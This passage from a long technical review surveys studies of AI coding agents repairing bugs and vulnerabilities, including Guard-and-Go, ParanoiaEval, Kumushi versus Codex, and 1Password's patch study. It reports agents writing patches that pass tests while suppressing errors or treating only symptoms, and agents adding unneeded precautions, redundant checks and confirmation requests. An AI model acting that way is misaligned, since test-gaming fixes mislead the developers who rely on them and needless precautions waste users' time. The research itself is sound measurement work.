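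The patched program still prints the error message but then continues to process a file it has just identified as the wrong type. A reviewer who checks only for missing log messages would miss the problem. Another rule forbids inserting an early exit in the middle of a block of code. An SPR patch to PHP did this by returning from a function just before the line that reports an invalid position in a string.

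Tan and colleagues built the rules into GenProg and SPR and ran both tools on 86 bugs. The number of bugs with a plausible but wrong patch fell only from 73 to 70 for GenProg and from 59 to 57 for SPR, because when a rule blocked one wrong patch, the tool usually found another. Correct patches went from 3 to 2 for GenProg and from 12 to 13 for SPR.

The rules had almost no effect on how many bugs the tools repaired, but they did make the wrong patches less harmful. For 19 bugs, the modified GenProg produced a patch that removed less functionality than the original tool's patch. The wrong patches also pointed to the faulty line more often, which helps a developer who uses them as a hint. SPR sometimes offers several patches for one bug. Across 49 bugs, the rules cut its total from 87 patches to 54, which left developers fewer to review, and all 33 of the removed patches were wrong.

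### Guard-and-Go: keeping the old code and adding a condition

Language models often keep faulty code that a developer would remove, and add code in front of it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and other issues from Python projects such as Django and SymPy. Each task comes with the patch that the project's developers wrote and tests that a new patch must pass.

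The researchers compared published results for five models: GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi-K2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Salesforce's SAGE. All five used the same agent software, OpenHands, so differences between agents could not distort the comparison. On 197 tasks that all five solved, the models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines the developers had deleted, but they deleted only 44.6% to 51.6% of those exact lines. They evidently found the right area of the program but made a different kind of change.

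To see what the models had written instead, the researchers had another language model, MiniMax-M2.7, compare each patch with the developers' version. It had to support each label with lines quoted from the patches, and the researchers rejected any label whose quoted lines did not exist. The comparison covered 2,358 patches, 1,703 of which had passed the benchmark's tests.

| Strategy | All patches | Passing patches | Pass rate |
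|---|---|---|---|
| Removed or replaced most of the code the developers removed | 1,197 | 1,020 | 85.2% |
| Kept that code and added a condition or bypass around it | 684 | 494 | 72.2% |
| Fixed the issue elsewhere in some other way | 477 | 189 | 39.6% |

The strategy in the middle row, which the researchers call Guard-and-Go, accounts for 494 of the 1,703 passing patches, or 29.0%. Each of the five models produced between 91 and 120 of these Guard-and-Go patches. GLM-4.6's were larger than the developers' patches in 97.8% of cases, compared with 33.0% for Opus 4.5.

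Guard-and-Go covers much more than error suppression, because the definition depends on what the developers deleted and not on whether an error disappears. Suppose a shop converts prices with an old table of exchange rates, and orders from Norway crash because the table has no entry for Norway. The developers replace the table:

```diff
 def local_price(order):
-    return order.total * OLD_RATES[order.country]
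+    return order.total * current_rate(order.country)
```

A model might keep the table and handle Norway separately:

```diff
 def local_price(order):
+    if order.country == "NO":
+        return order.total * current_rate("NO")
     return order.total * OLD_RATES[order.country]
```

Norwegian customers now see the right price. No error is hidden, since an order from another missing country still crashes, but everybody else keeps paying at the old rates. Another model might write this instead:

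```diff
 def local_price(order):
+    if order.country not in OLD_RATES:
+        return order.total
     return order.total * OLD_RATES[order.country]
```

This patch is also Guard-and-Go, and it suppresses the error. Customers from Norway, or from any other country missing from the table, see a price in the wrong currency. A test that only opens the page would accept both patches, but one that checks the Norwegian price would reject the second.

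### How many of these patches suppress an error

Ebrahimi and colleagues divided the Guard-and-Go patches into ten forms. They had language models describe a sample of patches, merged the descriptions until no new categories appeared, and then asked MiniMax-M2.7 to assign one form to each of the 684 patches. It did so for 550 and declined for the other 134. The numbers of passing patches below are calculated from the paper's pass rate for each form.

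| Form | What the patch does | Patches | Pass rate | Passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live fallback | Handles the reported case and leaves the old code in charge of all others | 221 | 68.3% | 151 |
| Special case | Adds a branch, or relaxes a condition, for one kind of input | 95 | 52.6% | 50 |
| **Missing-element bypass** | Returns a default when something required is absent | 60 | 81.7% | 49 |
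| **Failure-site symptom patch** | Suppresses or compensates for the symptom where it appears | 51 | 66.7% | 34 |
| **Exception capture** | Catches exceptions from the old code and returns a default | 43 | 53.5% | 23 |
| Added functionality | Adds new logic or parameters for the reported case | 35 | 74.3% | 26 |
| Output correction | Corrects a wrong result after the faulty calculation | 20 | 80.0% | 16 |
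| Rerouting | Steers problematic inputs away from the old code | 10 | 90.0% | 9 |
| Duplicate path | Keeps the old logic and adds a second route to the result | 8 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Compatibility shim | Restores an old value or decoding for a specific input | 7 | 71.4% | 5 |

Bold marks the three forms whose definitions match error suppression. Missing-element bypass is default substitution, usually combined with a crash-site guard. Exception capture adds a handler that returns a default, although the category includes both narrow and broad handlers. Failure-site symptom patches deal with the effect of a bad value without changing the code that produces it.

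Together these forms account for 106 passing patches (49 + 34 + 23), which is 21% of the passing Guard-and-Go patches and 6.2% of all 1,703 passing patches. If the sample is typical, a reviewer can expect about six such patches in every hundred that pass.

Of the patches that return a default for a missing element, 81.7% passed their tests, compared with 53.5% of those that catch an exception. The groups are small and the two forms turned up on different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Still, it suggests that tests are more likely to miss the less conspicuous form, returning a default, which linters also tend to miss.

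There are several reasons to think that 6% is too low. The most concrete is that the 134 unclassified patches passed unusually often. Of the 494 passing Guard-and-Go patches, 370 have a form, so the other 124 must come from this group, which gives it a pass rate of 93%. If these 124 suppressed errors at the same rate as the classified ones, the total would rise to about 8% of all passing patches. If all of them did, it would be 13.5%.

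Error suppression can also occur outside Guard-and-Go. If a developer deletes `prices[item]` and a model replaces it with `prices.get(item, 0)`, the classifier should put the model's patch in the first strategy, because the patch removes the old line. That strategy accounts for 60% of passing patches, and nobody sorted them by how they handle errors. For 123 of the 500 tasks, the developer's patch removed no lines of program code that the count could use. A model can still suppress an error on those tasks, but there is little or no developer-deleted code for it to keep.

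Other weaknesses could make the figure too high. A default for a missing element is sometimes correct, and the study did not check whether each default was justified. Patches that compensate for a symptom count as failure-site patches, even though they may produce a correct result. The labels also come from a language model. One of the researchers checked 50 of the 550, five from each form, and confirmed that the quoted lines matched the definitions, but did not check whether the patches were correct or what the model had overlooked.

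### A stricter test on 34 tasks

A patch that keeps code the developers deleted may still be a valid repair, so Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the tests to see how many patches had passed only because the tests didn't check for the deletion. They started with 69 tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' changes. For each task, they looked for the most important piece of deleted code, such as a condition or a whole block, and wrote a check that fails if that code is still there. They kept a check only if it failed on the original program and passed on the developers' version, which left 34 tasks.

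Because the published results dated from 2025, the researchers also ran four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, once each on every task. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) passed with the extra check. About a third of the patches that passed the original tests still contained the code that the developers had singled out for removal. The extra check lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate the least, by 17.6 percentage points, and those of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the most, by 23.5 points each.

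The choice of tasks makes the drop larger than it would be on the whole benchmark. The tasks all involve heavy deletion, and the researchers had set aside 24 others because a listed test already covered the deleted code, so the ordinary tests were least likely to catch undeleted code in the tasks that remained. The new check also examines the program's text without running it. It detects whether a line is still present but not whether the line does harm, so some of the 29 rejected patches may behave correctly. The experiment does show that newer models still keep code that developers remove, and that patches with this code can still pass the tests. It doesn't give a rate of error suppression, because the paper does not divide the 29 patches by form.

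The same researchers tested whether clearer prompts or extra training reduce the habit, which bears on how to instruct a repair agent.

### Precautions nobody needed

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents protect against failures that cannot happen. It contains 200 pairs of programming tasks built from 50 open-source Python and Go projects. The two tasks in a pair differ in one fact. In one version, something in the project or the instruction shows that a certain precaution is unnecessary, for instance that a function receives its input only from another part of the same program, which never passes an empty value. The other version omits or reverses this fact. The fact is always stated as a description of the situation, never as an order such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to draw the conclusion itself.

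Eight models attempted each of the 400 tasks three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. Claude models worked in Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, and GPT models worked in OpenAI's Codex. Another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, read the record of each run and decided whether it contained a precaution that the fact had made unnecessary. It agreed with human judgments on 96.5% of the 200 runs that people also judged.

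| Model | Precaution taken although the fact ruled it out | Same precaution taken when the fact was absent or reversed | Unneeded precaution when the project showed the failure could not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 78.7% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 45.5% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.7% | 51.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.0% | 52.5% | 28.0% |
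| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.2% | 42.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 41.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% |

The models took unneeded precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. Every model took fewer when the fact was present, but none stopped entirely. Models that solved more tasks did not take fewer unneeded precautions. Opus 5 solved 95.8% of the tasks, the second-highest share, but had by far the highest rate of unneeded precautions. The ordinary tests caught few of these precautions, since 92.7% of the runs with one still passed.

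These percentages are not rates of error suppression, because the benchmark counts many precautions that have nothing to do with handling errors. They include:

- making backup copies of files that version control already stores;
- running the whole test suite when the instruction asked for one test;
- repeating checks that an automatic system or a colleague will carry out;
- asking the user to confirm a decision the user has already made;
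- adding monitoring, locks or extra reports to work that does not need them.

The last column of the table comes closest to error suppression. It covers the 50 tasks in which the project itself shows that a failure cannot occur. Even there, 7 tasks concern broad exception handling, silent defaults or elaborate format checks on data that the program itself produces, and 11 concern guards against missing, mistyped or out-of-range values inside the program. Another 4 concern fallbacks for software versions that the project does not support, and the remaining 28 concern such things as backups, retries and locks. A guard on an internal value may also make an error visible sooner, rather than suppress it, by raising an exception when the value is wrong.

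Evidence in this group had a weak effect: averaged over all eight models, they took the precaution in 39.2% of runs when the project did not rule out the failure and in 30.2% when it did. The rate fell much further, from 78.5% to 26.4%, when the instruction stated how much checking to do. Luo and colleagues point out that the two kinds of evidence were also in different places. Facts about impossible failures were mostly in the project's files, where an agent may miss them or give them little weight, while limits on checking were in the instruction.

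When an agent adds a guard against a failure that cannot happen, the guard hides no errors at first. It can hide one later if someone changes the code that supplies the value so that it passes empty values, and the guard returns a default. The benchmark does not follow projects long enough to observe this, so its results measure how often agents add unneeded code, not how often that code later hides a defect.

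Developers still disliked the extra work. Luo and colleagues asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with an unneeded precaution unchanged, compared with 78% of the runs without one. The precautions lowered satisfaction by an average of 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

The tasks came from real use. The researchers automatically screened 18,922 records of developers working with coding agents, and two experts reviewed every passage the screening marked. The experts agreed that an agent had taken an unneeded precaution in 5,574 passages. The behaviour is therefore common outside benchmarks, but this count does not give a rate, because one record may contain several such passages and the screening covered all the kinds of precaution listed above.

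### Evidence from code in general use

Most claims that language models fill ordinary software with error-hiding code have weaker evidence behind them than these studies do. The largest figure comes from GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, who cite its 2026 report, GitClear examined 623 million code changes and found that "error-masking constructs" rose by 47% after 2023, while edits that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74%.

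The timing fits the spread of AI coding tools, and the second figure fits the reluctance to delete that Ebrahimi and colleagues measured. But a comparison between periods does not show who wrote the added constructs, and the total does not show how many of them hid an error that somebody needed to see. The 47% rise could be from a very small base. The figure is a reason to look more closely at error handling in recent code, but a poor basis for estimating how many AI-written fixes suppress errors.

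Working programmers have described the same habit. Luo and colleagues cite an October 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and suspected that their training was the cause. His observation as an experienced user helps explain why researchers took up the question, but it doesn't measure how often models suppress errors.

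All these figures measure unneeded precautions. Models can also leave out a check or handler that the program needs, and an agent that never added any precaution would have a perfect rate in the first column of the ParanoiaEval table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate there partly because it seldom takes precautions, even when nothing rules them out. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a higher rate but adjusts more to the facts. It took the precaution in 17.7% of runs when a fact ruled it out and in 51.3% when that fact was missing or reversed. This difference is more informative than the raw rate for choosing a repair tool, because the tool should handle errors that can occur and let unexpected ones show.

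In exercises where the only task was to delete code, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes failed by leaving part of the target in place, but more often by removing the target and then making other unwanted changes, mostly deleting too much. A model that deletes too much may remove a needed check, as GenProg did in libtiff. The deletions in a patch therefore deserve as much attention as its new conditions and handlers.

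## How often language models suppress errors when fixing crashes and vulnerabilities

The Python bugs in the previous section came with tests written by the projects' developers. Security repair usually starts with much less, often a single input that crashes the program. Current tools stop that crash in nearly every case. In the most detailed comparison so far, human raters judged that 15% of one tool's patches and 22% of another's left the defect in place, although all of these patches had passed every automatic check. Only some of these failed patches also hide an error, and the published labels allow only a rough estimate of how many.

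### The repair loop

Developers find many memory bugs by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. They build the program with a sanitizer, a compiler tool that stops the program when it misuses memory and prints a report. The report gives the type of error, the line where it happened and the crash stack, which is the chain of functions running at the time.

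In introducing its AutoPatchBench benchmark, Meta (2025) divides the repair of such a crash into analysing the report and the code, finding the root cause, patching, and verifying the fix. A repair agent works through these steps in a loop until every check passes. After each edit, a script rebuilds the program with the sanitizer, replays the PoC and runs the project's tests. If anything fails, the agent receives the output and tries again. The script checks only the result, so an agent can skip finding the root cause and still finish.

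Suppose an image viewer reads files like this:

```c
void read_header(FILE *f, struct image *img) {
    img->colours = read_int(f);             // this file claims 300
}

void read_palette(FILE *f, struct image *img) {
    for (int i = 0; i < img->colours; i++)
        img->palette[i] = read_colour(f);   // room for 256
}
```

The sanitizer stops the program at the 257th colour and reports the error in `read_palette`. An agent could add `if (img->colours == 300) return;` to that function, which stops this crash but not the one from a file whose header gives 301 colours. It could instead end the loop at 256. The palette can then no longer overflow, but the program reads the remaining 44 colours as picture data, and any other function that relies on `img->colours` may still run past the end of the palette. The root-cause fix is to have `read_header` reject the file.

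All three patches pass the replay. In the loop that Wang and colleagues built, a replay counts as a pass if the sanitizer reports nothing, even if the program exits with an error code. This rule makes sense because a correct patch often has to reject the input. But a viewer that displays nonsense passes just as one that refuses the file does. The project's tests are unlikely to tell the two apart, since most of them probably use valid images.

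The crash report also points the agent to where the program crashed, which is often a good place to start. In a study of Firefox crashes cited by Wang and colleagues, about 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack. The other 40% changed code that was not on the stack, as with `read_header`.

*SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), points out that vulnerability repair typically has one proof of concept (PoC) to work from, whereas ordinary program repair has a test suite. Benchmarks that score tools with the same few checks have the same weakness, which the security press covered in October 2026 in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026).

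### 178 vulnerabilities and three automatic checks

Wang and colleagues compared four tools on 178 memory-safety and related bugs from 30 open-source C and C++ projects of 5,000 to a million lines of code. In 117 cases, the program read or wrote outside a block of memory. Another 23 involved memory the program had already released, and 18 involved a null pointer. The rest were arithmetic errors and crashes that the sanitizer could not classify.

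All four tools used the same language model, GPT-5.2, so differences between them come from the software and instructions around it:

- **PatchAgent** lets the model read the code and search for the fault by itself.
- **LoopRepair** first analyses the path that the PoC takes through the program, using a technique called symbolic execution.
- **Codex** is OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent.
- **Kumushi**, the researchers' own tool, spends up to 12 hours fuzzing to find other inputs that cause a crash. It records which functions run on the way to each crash, ranks them, and gives the model the source code of the top 20 before it starts.

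The researchers replayed the PoC on each patched program and ran the developers' tests. Then they fuzzed the program for 12 hours, starting from the PoC, to find variants that still crashed it.

| Tool | Failed to build, or failed the PoC or tests | Passed the PoC and tests, crashed on a variant | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 |
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 |
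| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 |

LoopRepair's result is weak evidence about language models because its symbolic-execution component produced usable output for only 5 of the 178 bugs. Codex produced 174 patches that passed the PoC and the tests, but 21 of them (12%) crashed again during fuzzing, the third check. For Kumushi, the figure was 23 of 175 (13%). A few of these crashes may have come from a different bug nearby, since fuzzing from a PoC occasionally finds one.

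Twelve hours of fuzzing can also miss inputs that an attacker would find. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that attacks its own patches by building more exploits for the same vulnerability. In 41% of runs, a patch blocked the exploit that had prompted it but later failed against another. The gap between 12% and 41% suggests that a deliberate search for a bypass finds more than a fuzzer's random changes, but it doesn't measure how many bypasses the fuzzer missed, because the two studies used different bugs and methods.

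### How the raters judged the patches

Codex and Kumushi were practically tied on the automatic checks, so Wang and colleagues recruited eight graduate students with more than a year of experience in vulnerability research to review the patches. Three of them judged each patch independently, without knowing which tool had written it, and the majority decided its label. Each rater ran the PoC and worked out the root cause before labelling the patch a root-cause fix or a symptom fix. They could consult the developers' patch but did not have to accept it as correct.

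The raters labelled 34 (22%) of the 153 Codex patches that passed all three checks as symptom fixes, and 23 (15%) of the 152 Kumushi patches. Adding the patches that crashed during fuzzing gives a rough idea of what a team would accept if it relied only on the PoC and the tests. In this larger set, 55 of 174 Codex patches (32%) and 46 of 175 Kumushi patches (26%) either still crashed on a variant or treated only the symptom.

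The difference between 22% and 15% is not statistically significant. The difference was clearer when the raters compared the two tools' patches for the same bug. Among the 144 bugs for which both tools had a patch that passed everything, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 and Codex's for 39, and called 37 ties. If the tools were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the raters also considered precision and unrelated edits, so a preference does not always mean that only the preferred patch fixed the root cause.

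The comparison also does not show why Kumushi did better. Codex received neither the ranked list of functions nor Kumushi's instructions, which tell the model to prefer fixes at the source. Either could explain the difference. Kumushi also cost more, an average of $4.02 per bug against $0.86 for Codex.

The three raters often disagreed about individual patches. On average, two raters gave the same label to 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. Since there were two main labels, these percentages imply that all three raters agreed on only about three quarters of the patches. Because most patches were root-cause fixes, raters would often agree by chance. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.57 for Codex and 0.62 for Kumushi (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The totals are therefore more reliable than the label on any particular patch.

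### The 57 symptom fixes

The researchers sorted the 57 symptom fixes by how each one missed the defect.

| Category | What the patch does | Codex | Kumushi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-site guard | Adds a condition right at the failing operation and leaves the bad state in place | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Downstream guard | Protects one caller, while other callers can still trigger the bug | 4 | 5 | 9 |
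| Value masking | Clamps, pads or replaces the bad value, or supplies a default | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Corrupt-state tolerance | Detects or puts up with corrupted data after it has arisen | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Trigger block | Blocks the shape of the known input only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Incomplete coverage | Fixes one crash location but not another with the same cause | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lifetime masking | Keeps an object in memory so that nothing uses it after release | 2 | 1 | 3 |
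| Wrong location | Changes code that did not cause the bug | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ineffective guard | Adds a check that cannot trigger or tests the wrong condition | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the difference between the tools comes from the narrowest patches. Codex wrote 16 crash-site guards and trigger blocks, and Kumushi wrote 7. Kumushi wrote more root-cause fixes that reject invalid input where the program first reads it (12, compared with Codex's 4), as `read_header` should in the image viewer.

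Not every symptom fix suppresses an error. Value masking always does, because the program continues with a made-up value. A guard does if it skips the work silently, but not if it returns an error that the caller reports. The 8 value-masking patches, 2.6% of the 305 that the raters labelled, are therefore a lower limit on the number that suppress errors. If every guard, trigger block, tolerated corruption and masked lifetime also hid an error, the total would be 51, or 17%.

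Even 17% may not be the upper limit, because root-cause fixes can hide errors too. Bound checks are the largest group of these fixes (85 of 248). They make sure a position or length is valid before the program uses it. A bound check can reject bad input or stop reading without reporting an error, depending on how it is written.

### A crash spread over three functions

One of the symptom fixes was for libxml2, a widely used library that reads XML files. While reading, the library keeps a cursor, a pointer to the current position in the text, and another pointer to the start of the text. The cursor should never point to anything before the start. Three functions were involved in the crash:

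1. **`xmlHaltParser`** stops the parser after a failed attempt to load more text. It replaces the text with an empty string one byte long and sets the cursor to the start of it.
2. **`xmlParseNCNameComplex`**, which reads names, finds no character under the cursor. It moves the cursor back, tries to load more text, and would then move forward again. Because the cursor is already at the start, moving back puts it in front of the string.
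3. **`xmlParseQName`**, the function that asked for the name, checks whether the next character is a colon. It reads from the invalid position, and the sanitizer stops the program.

The sanitizer report places the crash in `xmlParseQName`, two steps after the parser halted. Codex followed the calls from there to `xmlParseNCNameComplex` and searched the code for other places that move the cursor back. It found only this one and patched it, without opening `xmlHaltParser`. With simplified names, its patch looks like this:

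```c
if (parser->state == ENDED) return NULL;
input->cur -= n;
GROW;                                  // try to load more text
if (parser->state == ENDED) {
    input->cur = input->start;
    return NULL;
}
```

Kumushi had `xmlHaltParser` near the top of its list, so the model saw at the outset where the halted parser leaves the cursor. It patched the same line as Codex in a different way:

```c
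back = min(n, input->cur - input->start);
input->cur -= back;
GROW;
if (parser->state == ENDED) return NULL;
input->cur += back;
```

Codex's patch checks whether the parser is marked as ended, and if the mark comes too late, the patch moves the cursor back to the start afterwards. Kumushi's patch never moves the cursor back past the start, whatever the parser's state. The researchers classed Kumushi's patch as a root-cause fix and Codex's as corrupt-state tolerance, because with Codex's patch, a parser that halts but reaches the subtraction before the mark is set would still move the cursor too far.

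The evidence for those labels comes from reading the code. Wang and colleagues give no input that gets past Codex's guards, and 12 hours of fuzzing found none. With either patch, the function returns null on the input that caused the report, and the parser stays halted. The researchers also trace the bad state to `xmlHaltParser`, which neither patch changes. Kumushi's patch counts as a root-cause fix because the cursor first leaves the text at the subtraction. A rater who thought `xmlHaltParser` should not leave the cursor in a one-byte string could reasonably have called both patches symptom fixes.

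Kumushi's patch also clamps a value. The clamp is legitimate because it loses no data and enforces the rule that the cursor must stay within the text, although it looks suspicious in a diff.

### Rejecting a bad file or decoding it anyway

A bug in libsndfile, a library for reading sound files, shows error suppression more clearly. In one compressed WAV format, the decoder unpacks the sound in groups of four bytes per channel. If a malformed file specifies a block size that doesn't divide into whole groups, the decoder writes past the end of its sample buffer.

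Kumushi's patch checks the block size when the library opens the file and returns an error code if the block alignment is bad. Codex's patch lets the decoder start and checks each write, skipping those outside the buffer. Both prevent the overflow. With Codex's patch, however, the library accepts a file it should have rejected, and the calling application gets no error about the bad header.

Codex had identified the missing block size check. It then read more of the surrounding code, including the encoder and the functions that jump to a position in the file, and dropped the check in favour of the conditions in the loop. Wang and colleagues saw similar drift in a preliminary test of PatchAgent. In 9 of 24 bugs that PatchAgent failed to fix in ten attempts each, the model had looked at the right line and then edited something else. In another 9, it never found the right location.

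Kumushi missed a root cause that Codex found in mruby, a Ruby interpreter. The interpreter's compiler sometimes rewrote an instruction into a longer one without adjusting a jump past it, so the program later jumped into the middle of an instruction and read outside a table. Kumushi added a bounds check on the table at the crash site. Codex wrote a small tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed that they were one byte out of place, and fixed the compiler. Kumushi's ranking depends on tracing data or calls back from the crash, and here it could trace them only as far as the compiled code.

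Wang and colleagues recorded where each patch intervened and what it left unrepaired, but not what the program did with the bad input afterwards, so their labels do not show which of the 57 symptom fixes fail open. A crash-site guard might return an error, which refuses the input, or skip one operation and continue, as Codex's did in libsndfile. A reviewer could look for the fixes that fail open by sorting the 57 patches by what the program returns when the new condition applies. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker could still exploit the remaining defects.

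### 1Password's study of six complex vulnerabilities

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a 1Password study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet published in August 2026, uses the phrase "fragile guard code" in its abstract for code that satisfies the tests without addressing the root cause. The news site CyberScoop has quoted the phrase about AI-written patches.

Researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including flaws in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. They chose difficult cases in which the official fix changed several files, functions or code paths. They collected 6,480 patches, varying the instructions and how much checking the models could do, and excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

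According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 patches were clean, meaning they fixed the vulnerability without wrongly changing anything else. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, introduced a new one, or both.

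When the prompt included carefully checked information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the prompt was wrong about the root cause or the direction of the fix. A bug report that confidently identifies the wrong function as the cause may therefore do more harm than one that only describes the crash, but 1Password does not report a figure for prompts without guidance.

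Of the patches that fixed the vulnerability, with or without side effects, more than a third blocked the route to the dangerous operation without removing it. This is the finding closest to Wang and colleagues' symptom fixes. For example, Spring AI, a Java library for building AI applications, had a flaw that let an attacker's text reach a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text so the component would not treat them as code. The correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. Escaping leaves the dangerous component in place, and an attacker may find a character that the patch missed.

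These patches do not necessarily suppress errors. Escaping a character changes the input, but the program may never have reported an error to suppress. The 1Password figures are therefore evidence about incomplete repairs, and only indirectly about hidden errors.

They also depend on an unreliable method of grading. Each model graded its own patches and the other model's, and the researchers averaged the two. In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), Davi Ottenheimer quotes several problems from later parts of the paper:

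- The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.
- For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained a known mistake in which a limit was off by one. The graders caught it in 24.
- The official Linux fix that the graders used as a model answer contained the same mistake, which the kernel developers corrected in their next change.
- For the Chrome flaw, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the vulnerability to another function instead of removing it. The graders rated many of these as clean.

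The Linux and Chrome errors make the models look better than they were, so the true share of clean patches for those two flaws is probably lower than reported. For the other four flaws, the direction of the error is unknown. Ottenheimer also quotes a much wider gap between correct and wrong guidance, 65.0% against 15.2%, but does not say whether those rates include patches that changed other behaviour.

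Ottenheimer calls the study disinformation, a stronger charge than this evidence supports. The researchers disclosed the grading problems in the paper, and 1Password released all the patches so that others could check them. But critics can fairly object that the headline figures appeared without those warnings. In a second critique, *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) points to arithmetic errors, inconsistencies in the text and missing references to earlier work, and calls for a correction or retraction. 1Password has since updated the work, in October 2026.

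The 26% is thus a rough estimate for six hard vulnerabilities and a poor guide to how often a model will fix an ordinary crash.

### Missing controls in 1,030 agent runs

The 170 silent failures mentioned in the first section come from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, in which Bai, Waseem and colleagues ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks in Python. If a patch passed basic functional checks but a security scanner or a risk score flagged it, a human reviewer examined it. The reviewer confirmed a failure in 16.5% of the runs.

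About 48% of these failures omitted a security control that the task needed, and 21% had an inadequate control. The other 31% introduced a new vulnerability. In one task, the agent had to repair code that passed outside input to the operating system's command line. Its patch added a length check and renamed some variables but still ran the command. The patch is insecure, but it hides no error, because the original code did not report one.

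The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the 16.5% should not be applied to current tools. In addition, more than half of the tasks asked for a secure version of a short code sample rather than a repair to an existing project. A more useful finding is that some of the agent systems included a second language model as a reviewer, and these reviewers did not stop the insecure patch in the confirmed cases.

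### How often developers' own patches fall short

People also write incomplete security patches. Wang and colleagues claim that developers often treat symptoms, citing three studies, but do not give a rate. The survey by Li and colleagues quotes earlier research in which about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully fix the vulnerability, and 5% introduced new problems. These figures apparently come from a 2017 study by Frank Li and Vern Paxson, one of the three that Wang and colleagues cite.

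The 7% measures something different from the 15% and 22% for Kumushi and Codex, so the figures don't show that models are two or three times worse. The raters counted a patch as a symptom fix if it left the defect in the code, even when nobody could produce an input that still caused a crash. Many developers' patches might fail that standard without anyone reporting them as incomplete.

The patches that crashed again during fuzzing, 12% for Codex and 13% for Kumushi, are a closer match to the human figure because the new crashes showed that the repairs were incomplete. But those patches were fuzzed for 12 hours on a program that crashed easily, and the developers' patches may not have been. The human figure would probably be higher if they had.

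*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that took developers more than one patch to fix. For CVE-2018-7191, a flaw in the Linux kernel, developers added a check on the name of a network device. The check introduced a new vulnerability, and a later patch corrected its logic. The paper warns researchers not to assume that patched code is safe. 1Password's graders ran into trouble by making this assumption when they compared patches with a faulty official fix.

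For a fair comparison, the same raters would need to judge the developers' patches for Wang and colleagues' 178 bugs without knowing that people had written them. Those patches already exist, since the raters consulted them. The researchers estimate that human review takes around 16 minutes per patch, so one rater could label all 178 in about 47 hours.

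## Deciding what the code should do when something fails

A reviewer can judge an exception handler or a new condition only after deciding what the program ought to do when that part fails. There are four possible responses:

- Refuse. The program does not carry out the guarded action and tells whoever asked for it. Patch D refuses Dana's request.
- Permit. The action goes ahead as if the check had passed, as in patch A.
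- Continue with reduced function. The program does the rest of its work without the failed part, or uses an older copy of the data it needs.
- Stop. The function, the request or the whole program ends with an error, as the original `can_open` did.

One handler can fall under two of these headings. If a web server's bot filter fails and the server keeps sending pages, the server is running with reduced function, but it is also letting in every bot. The reviewer therefore has to identify the action that the failed part was guarding, here a bot's access to the site, before deciding whether to allow that action.

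### The case for refusing

Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic argument for refusing access in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their design principles is "fail-safe defaults": a system should deny access unless it finds a condition that permits it.

Their reason is that people are more likely to discover mistakes that deny access. A mistake in a list of who may enter usually turns away somebody who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of who may not enter usually lets somebody in, and nobody complains. The JavaScript conditions `user?.isAdmin` and `user?.banned`, discussed earlier, differ in this way.

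Strictly, the principle is about designing access rules, but it also applies to exception handlers. When an access check crashes, the program has not found a condition that permits access, so it should refuse. Patch A instead grants access when the check has established nothing about the visitor.

The right response to a failure can differ between two actions that pass through the same component. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside can use to leave in an emergency but people outside can't use to enter.

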